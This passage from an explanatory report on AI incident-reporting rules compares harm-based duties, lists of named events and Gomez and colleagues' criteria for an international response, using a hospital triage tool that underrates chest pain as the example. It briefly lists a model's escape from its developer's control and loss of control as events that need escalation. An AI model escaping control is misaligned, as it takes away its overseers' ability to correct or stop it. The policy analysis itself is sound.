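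Their proposal concerns frontier models, but the same test gives an odd result for the triage tool. The flaw at stage 1 would be reportable if it came as a surprise, and so would the first near miss. By the time of the heart attack, everyone might already know that the tool underrates chest pain, so the worst event might not have to be reported. The test therefore has to supplement a duty to report harm. It also lets the company decide what is surprising, which is a milder version of the problem Arnold and Llerena see in the deception clause of California's law. Their proposal to let regulators adjust the scope as knowledge grows would help.

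The law can **list specific events** that must be reported whether or not anyone is hurt, as the health regulations do with smallpox. Arnold and Llerena would include at least model theft and loss of control. The EU's code of practice already does this for serious cybersecurity breaches. A list gives companies a clear date from which to count the reporting deadline, at least for an event as definite as theft.

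A list for frontier models would include none of the three triage stages. A health regulator could write its own list, and an entry such as "a tool gives a seriously wrong urgency score to a real patient" would cover stages 2 and 3. But any list contains only what its drafters thought of, and few would have thought of an AI model filing visa applications.

**Criteria for an international response.** Gomez and colleagues address a later decision, which is whether an incident that someone has already detected needs attention from other countries. Their eight criteria form a flowchart that ends in escalation, an alert or no action. It begins by asking whether AI was a cause and whether the system is in scope. Three kinds of event then lead straight to escalation, even if no harm has followed:

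- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- theft of the weights of a model whose capabilities would significantly increase the risk of misuse
- a model's escape from its developer's control.

For everything else, the questions cover related incidents, the type and severity of harm, whether it spreads across borders and whether it is permanent. The last question is whether a near miss or hazard has revealed a failure that could affect other developers or countries. If it has, the result is an alert.

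When the criteria were tested on ten real cases, five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. In one of the three, the authorities had disrupted an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The case was set aside because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A near miss can therefore lead to no action because its cause is uncertain, however bad the outcome could have been.

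The table applies each design to the triage tool, assuming that several countries use it.

| Design | Stage 1: flaw found in testing | Stage 2: nurse catches the low score | Stage 3: heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for harm, voluntary for near misses | Voluntary report | Voluntary report | Compulsory report |
| What the event reveals about risk | Report if the flaw is unexpected | Report the first case, perhaps not later ones | Report only if it reveals something new |
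| Named events, frontier-model list | No report | No report | No report |
| Named events, health regulator's list | No report | Report | Report |
| Criteria for an international response | Alert if the flaw may affect patients elsewhere | Probably an alert | Probably an alert, or escalation if many cases add up to severe harm |

The designs can work together because they suit different events. A short list of named events fits dangers that are rare, possibly irreversible and visible only to the developer. The arguments for compulsory reports are strong for these dangers, and volume is hardly a concern. For common errors, the argument for separate compulsory reports is weak, but a required count would still be useful. The hospitals with the triage tool could send the regulator a monthly total of the wrong scores that staff catch. If the total rose sharply, the regulator could ask for the details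 of each case before any patient was harmed.
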